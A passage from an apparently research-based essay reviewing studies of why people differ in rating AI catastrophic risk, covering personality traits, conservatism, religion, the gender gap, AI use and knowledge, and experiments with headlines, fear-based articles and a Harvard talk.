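| Knowledge of AI | – | – | – | −0.27 |

The only result that appears in every group is that people who dislike AI in general also think ChatGPT is dangerous. This is the least informative result, because the two opinions are nearly the same.

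More extraverted Serbian women saw less danger, but extraversion had no detectable effect among the men. The gap between the two coefficients is about two and a half standard errors, so it may be real, although the researchers tested many links, which made a gap this large more likely to appear by chance. The apparent gender difference for authoritarianism is almost certainly not real. The coefficients, 0.13 and 0.09, are nearly the same, and the men's was not significant mainly because there were far fewer men. Jovančević and colleagues note that they did not test whether men and women differ.

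In the second study, Serbs who scored higher on emotionality had more negative attitudes to AI (0.32), and these attitudes were associated with seeing more danger (0.56). The indirect effect of emotionality on perceived danger was therefore about 0.18 (the product of the two). But the first study, with four times as many Serbs, found no such link, and neither did the German analysis.

Serbian participants saw ChatGPT as more dangerous than German participants did, by about a third of a standard deviation. Nationality may not be the reason, because the Serbian participants also knew less about AI, and 71 per cent of them were women, compared with 37 per cent of the German participants. However, Dong and colleagues found, using data from 20 countries, that fears of AI vary systematically between cultures. A trait that matters in one country may not matter in another.

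The personality results are also fragile for other reasons. The trait scales had low internal consistency, a common estimate of reliability, with values between 0.29 and 0.59. Jovančević and colleagues removed non-significant links from their model and refitted it to the same data, which tends to make the remaining links look stronger than they are. They describe the analysis as exploratory.

### Which personality results replicate

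Neuroticism is the personality trait most consistently linked to negative views of AI, but mostly in studies of general attitudes rather than catastrophic risk. *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* found that students who scored high on neuroticism had more negative views of AI. *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* found that more neurotic Chinese medical students were more concerned about privacy and data security. This association was small, with each extra point of neuroticism associated with 0.05 points more concern (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.09).

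In *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein and colleagues (2024) also expected neurotic people to view AI more negatively, partly because earlier research had found that they felt more uneasy after meeting a humanlike robot. But a later team's summary of the results listed agreeableness, age and belief in conspiracies as the predictors, not neuroticism.

The evidence on agreeableness is contradictory. Agreeable people were more positive about AI in Stein's research and in the American study of p(doom) attitudes, and the agreeable Chinese medical students worried less that AI would make care less humane. But agreeable nursing students were more negative about AI. Agreeable people might trust a new technology or worry about the patients and colleagues it could harm, so the result may depend on which reaction a questionnaire prompts.

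Both student studies found that people higher in openness tend to like AI more. In Jovančević's smaller Serbian sample, this seemed to depend on how much people knew about AI. More open people saw less danger in ChatGPT if they knew more about AI, but more danger if they knew less. Nobody seems to have replicated this finding.

### Conservatism

Some psychologists treat political conservatism as partly a disposition to prefer the familiar and react strongly to threats. If they are right, conservatives should find AI riskier than liberals do.

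In a survey of 400 Americans reported in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021), more socially conservative people saw more risk in relying on AI for medical diagnosis (standardised coefficient 0.14) and for driving cars (0.22), after controlling for age, gender, income and education. Conservatism by itself explained 2 per cent of the variance in the ratings for medical diagnosis and 5 per cent in those for driving.

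Conservatism had its weakest link with perceived risk on the question about AI in general, where the coefficient was 0.08 and not statistically significant. This question was the closest to catastrophic risk, because participants had just read that AI might become more intelligent than humans, develop its own goals and start to manipulate or hurt people.

Castelo and Ward argue that conservatives are less comfortable with AI because they see it as riskier. For medical diagnosis, conservatism had a total effect on comfort of −0.12. Its effect on perceived risk was 0.13, and perceived risk had an effect of −0.67 on comfort, so perceived risk accounts for 0.13 × −0.67 ≈ −0.09, about three-quarters of the total. For AI in general, the same calculation gives about a quarter. But the questions about risk and comfort overlap so much that perceived risk is bound to look important.

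More recent surveys have not found that conservatives are generally more afraid of AI. *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 159 Americans about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts to improve itself. Its fear scale included the concern that such an AI would become uncontrollable. The correlation between political orientation and this fear was not significant (0.11). In YouGov's polls on the end of humanity, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023, but by September 2026 liberals were 17 percentage points more likely to be concerned.

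A general sensitivity to threat does not easily explain that gap, since it should make conservatives more worried about extinction, not less. People may instead be following politicians and news sources they trust, whose positions on AI can change within a few years. The early results about cars and medicine may still be correct, because trusting a machine to drive is different from expecting machines to end humanity.

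### Religion and the end of the world

Coelho and colleagues also asked participants how religious they were. More religious participants expected worse consequences from the singularity, with a correlation of 0.21, which explains about 4 per cent of the variance. The consequences included more loneliness, so the scale measures general pessimism about very advanced AI, not expectations of extinction. The correlation between religiosity and fear of the singularity was 0.15, just short of significance in a sample of this size. The two correlations are too similar to conclude that religion affects expectations but not fear.

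What people believe about the end of the world may matter more than how religious they are. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes a survey of 1,409 American adults by Matthew Billet and colleagues. Nearly one in three expected the world to end within their lifetime. The researchers measured five beliefs about how it would happen:

- how soon the end will come
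- whether humans will cause it
- whether God or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much personal influence the respondent has over it
- whether it will be a good or a bad thing

Each participant then read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The technological risks included unregulated AI. People who thought the world would end soon, or that humans would cause its end, rated their assigned risk as more severe. Those who expected the end soon were also more supportive of extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget on the problem. People who believed the end would have a divine cause were less supportive of such measures.

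Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were especially likely to expect the end to have a divine cause and lead to something better. People who saw the end as good were more willing to tolerate the risks, but they also supported extreme measures more, which puzzled the researchers.

These patterns remained after controlling for neuroticism, political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking, so apocalyptic beliefs don't seem to simply reflect an anxious personality. But the results combine all five kinds of risk, and only about 280 people would have read about technology. Risk perception could also cause apocalyptic beliefs, instead of the other way around. Someone who already thinks AI will probably kill everyone by 2040 should, to be consistent, say that the end is near and that humans will cause it.

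### The conjecture about forecasters

One reader of the eight-week forecasting study suggested online that neuroticism and openness explain why the two sides hardly changed their views. In this view, neurotic people start by assuming the world is dangerous, and open people are more willing to take strange ideas seriously. The concerned group would then score higher on both traits.

The conjecture would explain why the two sides disagreed far less about events before 2030 than about extinction by 2100. Forecasters can base short-term predictions on recent trends, but they have so little data about extinction by 2100 that their answers depend mostly on general assumptions about how often terrible and bizarre things happen. Personality could affect those assumptions without affecting a forecast for next year.

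The gap between the groups is probably too large for this to be the main explanation, however. At the start, the concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' (25 per cent against 0.10). Suppose forecasts of extinction typically vary by a factor of ten, so that one standard deviation is a tenfold difference, and that each trait correlates with them at 0.2. If the concerned group were two standard deviations higher on both traits, which would be an enormous difference, and the traits were unrelated to each other, its forecasts would be higher by a factor of

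10^(0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 2) = 10^0.8 ≈ 6

A sixfold difference would matter, but it would not explain a fortyfold one. To explain the larger difference, the correlations would have to be much stronger among forecasters than the personality studies so far suggest.

The evidence on openness also seems to count against the conjecture, since open people in the student samples liked AI more. However, many AI scientists see both high risks and high benefits, which suggests that a person can like AI and still give a high probability of catastrophe. That also means a study of general attitudes can't support the conjecture.

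Researchers could test this by giving a full-length personality questionnaire to everyone in a forecasting tournament. The questionnaire should come before the tournament because spending weeks on human extinction might make people more anxious. About 200 forecasters would give a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, whereas the eight-week study, with 22 people, could detect only correlations above about 0.4.

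Neuroticism and openness should also affect forecasts differently. If neuroticism matters because it makes the whole world seem dangerous, neurotic forecasters should also give higher probabilities to nuclear war and pandemics. If openness matters because it makes people receptive to strange ideas, it should raise estimates for AI more than for nuclear war, which people already accept as possible. Both traits should predict differences *within* each group. If they don't, the traits may only reflect which communities the participants came from.

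No study appears to have measured the personality of AI developers alongside their ratings of catastrophic risk. Field found that the least concerned AI experts were the least familiar with safety concepts, but familiarity is a measure of knowledge rather than personality. The Dark Triad survey included people who said they knew machine learning, and Coelho and colleagues compared people with and without programming skills. The programmers expected the consequences of the singularity to be slightly less bad but were not significantly less afraid of it. Neither group is a good substitute for people who build advanced AI, who may have an unusual mix of personalities. If the most anxious people avoid such jobs, developers will vary less in neuroticism than the public does, and the trait will explain less of their disagreement about risk.

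### What personality implies about who is right

Some critics attribute predictions of AI catastrophe to paranoia or a habit of imagining the worst. But a belief can have an emotional cause and still be true. An anxious engineer, for example, may inspect a bridge more often than her relaxed colleague and so find a real crack.

The argument also works equally well against people who see little danger. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence*, based on 543 people from several countries, introduces "AI pessimism aversion", a tendency to take an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits by neglecting its dangers. The researchers relate it to internal locus of control, the sense of steering one's own life. A confident person may therefore dismiss a real danger for reasons that have as little to do with AI as another person's anxiety. (Calling a view "overly" optimistic already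 assumes that the dangers are real, so the label can't be used to prove it.)

Personality still affects how much others should learn from a person's rating. A warning is informative if the person would be much more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose one researcher would warn of danger in 60 per cent of cases where AI is dangerous and in 10 per cent of cases where it is safe. Her warning multiplies the odds of danger by six. A very anxious colleague might give a warning in 90 per cent of the dangerous cases and 80 per cent of the safe ones, so his warning would raise the odds by only an eighth. Likewise, reassurance from someone who never worries about anything is very weak evidence of safety.

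Nobody knows these percentages for real experts, because no one has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. If neuroticism correlates with risk ratings at only 0.1 or 0.2, as most of the evidence so far suggests, learning that an expert is anxious justifies only a slight adjustment to their estimate. Asking what the estimate is based on is much more useful.

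## Exposure to AI through work, use and knowledge

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill software engineers and people who have never used a chatbot alike. Exposure to human extinction barely differs between people, so it can't explain why they rate the risk differently. Age is a partial exception, because someone aged 20 is much more likely than someone aged 80 to be alive for a disaster in 2070. If exposure to the harm drove the ratings, young people should worry most, but in the Russian Field poll, people under 30 were the least likely to call fears of losing control of AI justified.

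People differ in their exposure to AI's nearer harms, to the technology itself and to information about it. A call-centre worker whose employer is testing chatbots is exposed to a nearer harm, losing her job, even if she never uses AI. A student who writes essays with ChatGPT every day may have no idea how it works. A retired lawyer who has read three books on AI risk but never used AI is exposed only to information about it.

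### A gamble, a job and the gender gap

*Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*, by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, comes closest to separating exposure from disposition. The researchers considered two possible explanations for why women are more sceptical of AI than men, that women dislike risk more in general and that they have more to lose from AI. The full study appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in January 2026. Its data come from an opt-in YouGov panel in November 2023, according to Caltech, where one of the researchers works.

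The most detailed summary is The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. In the study it covers, 3,049 American and Canadian respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the potential risks of generative AI (AI that produces content such as text and images) outweigh its benefits for them and their communities. This measures general outlook, not perceptions of catastrophic risk.

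To measure risk aversion, the researchers offered a hypothetical choice between $1,000 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of $2,000. Both are worth $1,000 on average, so the researchers classed people who took the sure money as risk-averse. They measured exposure mainly by education, assuming that people with a degree can adapt more easily, and checked the results against scores for how exposed each occupation is to AI and automation.

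Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, both below the midpoint of 5, so neither group leaned towards saying that the risks are greater. The gap of 0.49 points is about 11 per cent of the men's score, or about 5 per cent of the whole scale. *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men*, from Northeastern Global News, presents the 11 per cent figure as how much "more likely" women are to think the risks outweigh the benefits, which is a different claim that the averages don't support.

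Women chose the guaranteed money more often than men at each level of education. Among people without a degree, women also held jobs that were more exposed to automation. Borwein and colleagues call risk aversion and exposure the two key drivers of the gender gap, but they don't report in their abstract how much of it each explains. The subgroup results suggest that neither explains all of it.

Men and women who took the gamble saw about the same amount of risk in AI. Among those who took the sure money, women saw more. If the gap existed only because more women than men are risk-averse, it would disappear in both groups. The part that comes from the *number* of risk-averse people is roughly

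(share of women who are risk-averse − share of men who are) × extra AI risk that risk-averse people see

Suppose, as an invented example, that 75 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men took the sure money, and that risk-averse people rated AI 0.6 points higher than everyone else. Risk aversion would then explain only 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 points of the 0.49-point gap between women and men. For it to explain the whole gap at the same percentages, risk-averse people would have to rate AI more than 3 points higher.

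Risk aversion could still matter more than this result suggests, because a single gamble measures it only crudely. It puts someone who slightly prefers a sure $1,000 in the same group as someone who would settle for a sure $400. If the women in that group disliked risk more than the men, they would see more risk in AI. A series of gambles with different sums would show whether the women were more risk-averse.

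Exposure also leaves part of the gap between women and men unexplained. People without a degree saw more risk in AI, but women saw more than men with the same education. Fortune (2026) reports that women saw more risk than men whether AI was likely to complement their jobs or automate them. Education is a rough measure of exposure, since graduates differ from other people in income and what they read. Generative AI may also threaten office work that earlier machines did not, in which case a degree offers less protection than the researchers assumed.

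### Certain and uncertain benefits

ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* also describes an experiment in which respondents read about a company considering generative AI. The researchers randomly varied the chance that adopting it would create more jobs than it destroyed, from 100 per cent down to 30. When a net gain was certain, men and women supported the company's plan about equally. At 30 per cent, women's average support was 2.63 out of 5 and men's was 2.98. Women also became more favourable to government intervention as the odds worsened, while men's views on regulation barely changed.

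Magistro concludes that the gap comes from aversion to uncertainty. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a 30 per cent chance of more jobs is both worse and less certain than a guarantee. Women may have minded the likely job losses more. A version in which the company was certain to cut jobs would distinguish the two explanations. The gap should close again if women are more averse to uncertainty, and should be at its widest if they mind job losses more.

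There is less evidence on whether the gender gap extends to catastrophic risk. Castelo and Ward found that men saw significantly less risk than women in AI in general, a question that followed a description of AI developing its own goals and hurting people. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, women scored higher than men on fear of a "cybernetic revolt", with an average of 3.10 against 2.95. The test statistic for that difference is t = 2.06 with 1,149 degrees of freedom (roughly, the sample size), so the variance explained by gender is

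R² = t² ÷ (t² + degrees of freedom) = 4.24 ÷ 1,153 ≈ 0.004

or 0.4 per cent. The researchers compared men and women on nine kinds of anxiety, and a result this close to the threshold of significance could be due to chance. Even if it is real, knowing people's gender hardly helps to predict how much they fear a machine uprising.

### Exposed jobs and the sense of threat

Researchers who study automation often score occupations by routine task intensity, which is how much of the work consists of repetitive tasks that follow rules. This measure is objective, but it doesn't capture differences between people in the same occupation. A bookkeeper who is about to retire gets the same score as one who has just taken out a mortgage. The alternative is to ask people how likely they think they are to lose their job to a machine.

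*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reviews studies that use the two kinds of measure to predict which social policies workers want. Most find similar effects for both, but the measures aren't always interchangeable. Sacchi, Guarascio and Vannutelli found that people in routine jobs were more supportive of policies such as unemployment benefits, while people's own sense of risk made no difference.

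Workers also tend to think that AI threatens other people more than themselves. According to the Phoenix Center's *Substance or Spectacle?*, an analysis of Pew data, nearly three in four American workers were concerned about AI's effect on workers in general, but only one in three about its effect on them personally. Clearer Thinking found a smaller difference across 16 possible concerns. On a scale from 0 to 5, participants were on average half a point more concerned for society than for themselves, and 54 per cent were equally concerned for both.

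Many people evidently don't base their view of what AI will do to society on their own position. A catastrophe is a harm to society, so how exposed a person's job is to AI is probably a poor guide to how they rate catastrophic risk. In the anxiety study, men were slightly more anxious than women about AI replacing them at work (2.95 against 2.83), but women feared a machine revolt more. This also suggests that worry about one's own job is not the main source of fear of AI, because if it were, the same group should score higher on both.

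### What using AI does to worry

People who use AI less tend to be more anxious about it. In *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, for example, women reported using AI less, knowing less about it and being more anxious about it than men. Using AI may reassure people, but people who are worried about AI may also avoid it.

A survey could find that daily users of AI are less worried about it than other people, even if using AI had not changed anyone's mind. Suppose that half of 1,000 people are worried about AI, and that 30 per cent of the worried and 60 per cent of the unworried use it every day. Then 150 of the 450 daily users are worried, or a third, compared with 350 of the other 550, or 64 per cent, which is a gap of 30 percentage points.

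Haslberger and his co-authors avoided this problem by deciding at random who would use AI. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK with ChatGPT accounts, although 23 per cent never used theirs. Everyone did three short work tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated text. The researchers encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT for the tasks and told the other 537 not to.

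Afterwards, the people who had used ChatGPT were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to agree that AI "poses a serious threat to humanity" or that governments should limit some forms of it. Ignoring the survey weights, the standard error of each difference is at most about 3 percentage points, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect of ten minutes with a chatbot, but their experiment was smaller and their participants only chatted. The British users did tasks with ChatGPT, and most found it useful for them.

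This is the best evidence that using AI lowers the perceived risk of harm close to the scale of a catastrophe. But the reason may have little to do with the danger itself, since rewriting an email doesn't teach people whether a future AI system could escape human control. The result looks more like the affect heuristic, with AI seeming safer to people because they had just found ChatGPT useful. The researchers asked their questions minutes after the tasks, so the effect may have faded by the following week. Some people may also have taken "a serious threat to humanity" to mean mass unemployment, and others extinction.

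Using ChatGPT made no overall difference to whether people expected to lose their jobs, but on one of the two questions about this, the results differed between women and men. Among women, 13 per cent of those who had not used ChatGPT thought they might lose their job to someone with better technological skills, compared with 7 per cent of those who had. Among men, the share was 8 per cent for those who had not used it and 10 per cent for those who had. Half an hour of practice may have given some women more confidence in their own skills, although few people of either sex expected to lose their jobs.

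The effect of use may also have changed since then. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) notes that in mid-2023 such tools were new and few workplaces relied on them, and that people may feel more at risk as companies use AI more widely. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which compares two waves of a Swiss survey, reports that people became less willing to accept AI while contact with it grew. People also saw far more news about AI over that period, and the news could have worried them more than use reassured them, so this finding is consistent with the British experiment.

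Researchers could run a longer test with an employer that introduces a compulsory AI tool in some offices before others. Staff wouldn't have chosen to use the tool, so those in the early offices should start out no less worried than the rest. Researchers could compare the two groups after six months, by which time the early users would also have seen the tool fail.

### Knowledge, claimed and tested

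Sjöberg's studies of other hazards suggest that people who know more tend to see slightly less risk. For AI, whether they see more or less risk seems to depend on what they know and how the researcher asks about the risk.

Na, Liu and Yan (2026) surveyed 441 consumers for *A double-edged impact of AI literacy*, measuring their ability to understand, use and critically evaluate AI. More literate people were more willing to use both chatbots and medical AI, but the part of this relation that ran through perceived risk was negative (−0.03 for chatbots and −0.08 for medical AI). Each figure multiplies the effect of literacy on perceived risk by the effect of perceived risk on willingness. Since people who see more risk in AI are normally less willing to use it, a negative result should mean that more literate people perceived more risk. One possible reason is that people who understand how a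 chatbot works know that it can invent facts. The effect was tiny, though. For chatbots, a positive link through the good that people thought AI does for society was about ten times as large (0.32).

That study covered the risks of consumer products. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked attendees of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026 about existential risk directly. Before the talk, attendees' familiarity with the subject had no significant correlation with how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. With 89 people in the analysis, only a correlation above about 0.2 would have been significant, so the survey could easily have missed one of the size Sjöberg reports. People who attend a talk about AI risk are also likely to be interested in it already, however much they know about it.

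*Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) surveyed 139 students at one American university, mostly in computer science and data science, and found that the same students could appear more or less aware of risk depending on the questions. The students rated their concern about 12 named risks, including biased decisions and autonomous weapons, and then judged ten applications of AI that were described without mentioning their risks. For example, one description covered a platform that ranks job applicants but did not mention that it might discriminate.

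Students who specialised in AI were more concerned about the named risks than other students, but they saw less risk in the applications and were more willing to adopt them. The apparent effect of AI training on concern therefore depends on whether a survey asks about named risks or applications. The comparison is rough, because only 23 of the students came from outside the AI-related programmes. Still, it gives reason for caution about surveys that ask AI experts to rate a list of dangers, since experts may recognise the names without having the dangers in mind when they look at an actual system.

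The gender difference in awareness of risk was also narrower among students with more technical education. This fits the idea that women see more risk in AI partly because they have had less contact with it. A fixed difference in risk aversion wouldn't explain the narrower gap. But women who chose to study computer science may already have been less worried about technology.

Most of these researchers relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge. Self-ratings partly measure confidence, and since women rate their knowledge of AI lower than men do, the ratings may also reflect the gender gap they are supposed to explain. It would help to test people with factual questions, such as whether engineers write a chatbot's answers in advance, and compare their scores with their self-ratings. No study appears to have done this with catastrophic risk as the outcome. Field's survey of experts comes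 closest because it asked about particular ideas from AI safety, but respondents still reported their own familiarity with them.

### Exposure, perception and traits in one study

No published study appears to have used exposure, perception and traits together to explain ratings of catastrophic risk among both AI developers and the public. The closest is *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* by O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023). In April and May 2021, they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students on an online master's programme at Georgia Tech. Most of the students worked in technology, and about 12 per cent worked directly in AI.

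The survey covered something from each of the three explanations. It asked what type of job people had, how much they thought they and society would benefit from AI, and how they felt about risk and technology in general. It also measured two cultural values, individualism and egalitarianism. But the outcomes were support for using AI, managing it carefully and regulating it, and did not include a rating of risk, catastrophic or otherwise.

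The researchers fitted their main model only to the public, because there were too few technology workers. It shows how much of the variance in perceived benefit each set of predictors explained:

| Predictors of perceived benefit from AI (public only) | Benefit to self, R² | Benefit to society, R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job type, education, age, income and other background | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| The same, plus values, risk aversion and distrust of technology | 0.27 | 0.26 |

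Dispositions roughly doubled the variance explained, even though they entered the model last. Some of this increase may come from overlapping questions, since the measure of distrust of technology included the statement that it "has become dangerous and unmanageable". Job type was only one of many background variables, so exposure through work must explain less than the 11 to 13 per cent in the first row, and probably much less.

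O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that risk-averse people were more supportive of AI, which seems to contradict Borwein and her colleagues. One team measured risk aversion with a gamble for money, the other with a questionnaire about everyday risks. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also controlled for distrust of technology. If many risk-averse people are wary of AI because they distrust technology, that control removes their main reason to oppose it, and the remaining link between risk aversion and support could well be positive. For example, a cautious person who trusts technology might prefer a self-driving car to a tired human driver. So it is still unclear whether risk aversion by itself makes people see AI as more dangerous.

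Using the same questionnaire for developers and the public would not be enough. Of the technology workers, 97 per cent had analytical jobs, compared with 25 per cent of the public, so job type could explain almost none of the disagreement among technology workers. Daily use of AI would probably also vary too little among developers to explain their disagreements. It would be better to measure what developers do with AI, such as how many hours a week they supervise systems that act on their own, using work records where possible.

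The study would also need to ask everyone for the probability of a defined catastrophe by a given date, and to measure traits and perceptions on separate days from that estimate. About 1,000 developers and 1,000 members of the public would be a reasonable size. The difference between a correlation among developers and the same correlation among the public would then have a standard error of roughly

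√(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.045

That would be precise enough to show that risk aversion matters more among the public than among developers if the correlations were 0.20 and 0.05, but not if they were 0.20 and 0.15. Surveying the same people again a year later would help show whether people became less worried after they started using AI more, or were already less worried beforehand.

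## Experiments with headlines, arguments and discussion

Surveys can't easily show whether people worry about AI catastrophe because of what they read, or read about it because they worry. Experimenters can address this by randomly choosing who reads an article. In a large sample, the readers and non-readers then have nearly the same mix of anxious people, programmers and conservatives, and are also alike in ways nobody thought to measure. If the two groups' average ratings of the risk differ by more than chance would produce, the article caused the difference.

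Researchers can't randomly assign people neuroticism or ten years of work at a software company, so experiments test the influence of such traits only indirectly. If a single article moved most readers' ratings from 1 per cent to 40 per cent, lasting dispositions could hardly have much influence on those ratings. The measured effect is also an average, so it doesn't show which readers changed their minds, because nobody knows what each of them would have answered without the article.

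### Headlines about extinction

Some critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, and preregistered their hypotheses for all three. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

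One group saw five headlines and opening passages about existential risk. Other groups saw five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants in the first experiment rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question could mix up likelihood and severity. In the second experiment, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They asked all three questions in the third.

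| Effect of existential headlines, compared with no headlines | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | 0.28* | – | 0.25* |
| Capability to cause existential risks (1–10) | – | – | 0.31 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks (1–5) | 0.18* | – | 0.12 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks (1–10) | – | – | 0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1–10) | – | 0.36 | 0.07 |
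| Impact of immediate risks (1–10) | – | −0.42 | 0.11 |

An asterisk marks results that stayed significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because the researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses.

The headlines raised concern about existential risk, but only slightly. A rise of 0.25 on the five-point scale is equivalent to one person in four moving up one step. That is about 6 per cent of the scale's range, and the 0.31 rise on the ten-point scale is only about 3 per cent. All the effects on existential risk that the article reports come from the capability question, the vaguest of the three. It is less clear that the headlines made anyone think a catastrophe within ten years was more likely.

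Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. The only result that suggests distraction is a drop of 0.42 points in their perceived impact in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the third study the estimate was slightly positive, and its margin of error excludes a fall of more than about 0.2 points. The two estimates are at least 2.5 standard errors apart, a difference that would be unlikely by chance. They might differ because half of the second sample was British, or because each person in it rated only one statement about each kind of risk.

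But ratings can't fully settle the argument about distraction, because a participant can rate every danger on the list as serious. Critics also worry that journalists and legislators may spend their limited time on extinction risk. To test that, researchers would have to make people choose between dangers, or study what legislators do.

Whichever headlines they had seen, participants thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and less likely to cause it. They did not rate their worry, and they rated the two kinds of harm about equally significant if they happened. Yet the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a press release about the study, describes people as "much more worried" about present risks. The similar significance ratings are as strange as the Germans' fairly mild ratings of the end of humanity,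 and the same explanations may apply.

Hoes and Gilardi also ran a factor analysis, in which existential and immediate risks loaded on different factors. Someone who rates one existential risk highly will therefore tend to rate the others highly too, but that rating is less predictive of how they rate bias or job losses. This suggests that general worry about AI is a poor substitute for a rating of catastrophic risk.

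### Frightening articles and human-sounding machines

The tone of a message could matter as well as its subject. Johanna's *is fear productive when communicating ai x risk* reports an experiment from her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the danger, one on promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

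The frightening article raised ratings of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one. The frightening article increased the share of people who called the risk "extremely high" from 2 to 9 per cent, and cut the share who called it "extremely low" to a third of the control group's. With about 300 people in each group, the seven-point rise is nearly four standard errors. But more than 90 per cent of the article's readers still chose a rating below "extremely high". Readers also found it less credible, which offset some of its effect.

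Johanna used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could have produced the result. She warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI as if it were a person, with phrases such as "how they think", changes people's views of it. They gave 718 Americans articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, in versions with and without such language, and asked them about AI before and after reading. The wording made little or no difference to almost every answer, including those about losing control of AI, although critics often blame such language for inflating fears.

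Another 97 people read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they saw AI's effect on society as less positive. Their answers are about 147,000 times more probable if reading changed people's views than if it didn't. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, is very strong evidence of a change but doesn't measure its size. Readers also lost some confidence in safety testing. The result was inconclusive for loss of human control, the outcome closest to catastrophic risk.

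Hou and colleagues asked the same question before and after the reading on only one of these three topics, AI's effect on society. For safety testing and loss of control, the questions differed, which could explain some of the apparent change, or lack of it. The other 718 people answered the same two sets of questions, so comparing their changes with those of the 97 would remove this problem.

### Changes in a stated probability

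The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise awareness of such dangers, has reported much larger shifts. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (Otto, 2023) summarises its first study, in which 500 Americans and Dutch people each read an article or watched a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. In the group's follow-up in April 2023, 350 Americans each saw one of seven items, and the average rise ranged from about 4 to 11 percentage points. The largest rise followed a *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for shutting down AI development.

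Everyone in these two studies saw a message, so there was no control group. A person who gives a number, watches a video about extinction and then gets the same question again can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll from 2024, found a much smaller change. Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven short arguments and estimated it again. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. About 65 per cent of people kept their estimate, 20 per cent raised it and 15 per cent lowered it. In a sample of 500, that is 100 increases and 75 decreases, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6 per cent of the time.

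One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It was presented as showing that AI might threaten humanity, but its only content was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, though it was among the three worst at raising estimates. So a high rating for being compelling is not much evidence that an argument has persuaded anyone.

The argument that experts take the danger seriously did worst. A commenter on the poll suggested that this was because it gave 5 per cent as an example of what experts believe, when the participants' own median estimate was already 11 per cent and their average was 24 per cent. An argument meant as a warning may therefore have reassured participants whose own estimates were higher than 5 per cent.

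In a smaller first round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. A message that persuades people on its own may therefore fail in a newspaper that also quotes a sceptic. Experts may be even harder to persuade, since Field's reading passages had no detectable effect on them and forecasters disagreed nearly as much after eight weeks of argument as before.

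### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. He talked for 13 minutes, spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and Kestin wrote together, compares the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

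The 89 participants twice chose a percentage range for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The average, based on the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 range, which makes the change look bigger than it was, because the ranges were wide and 54 people chose the same one both times.

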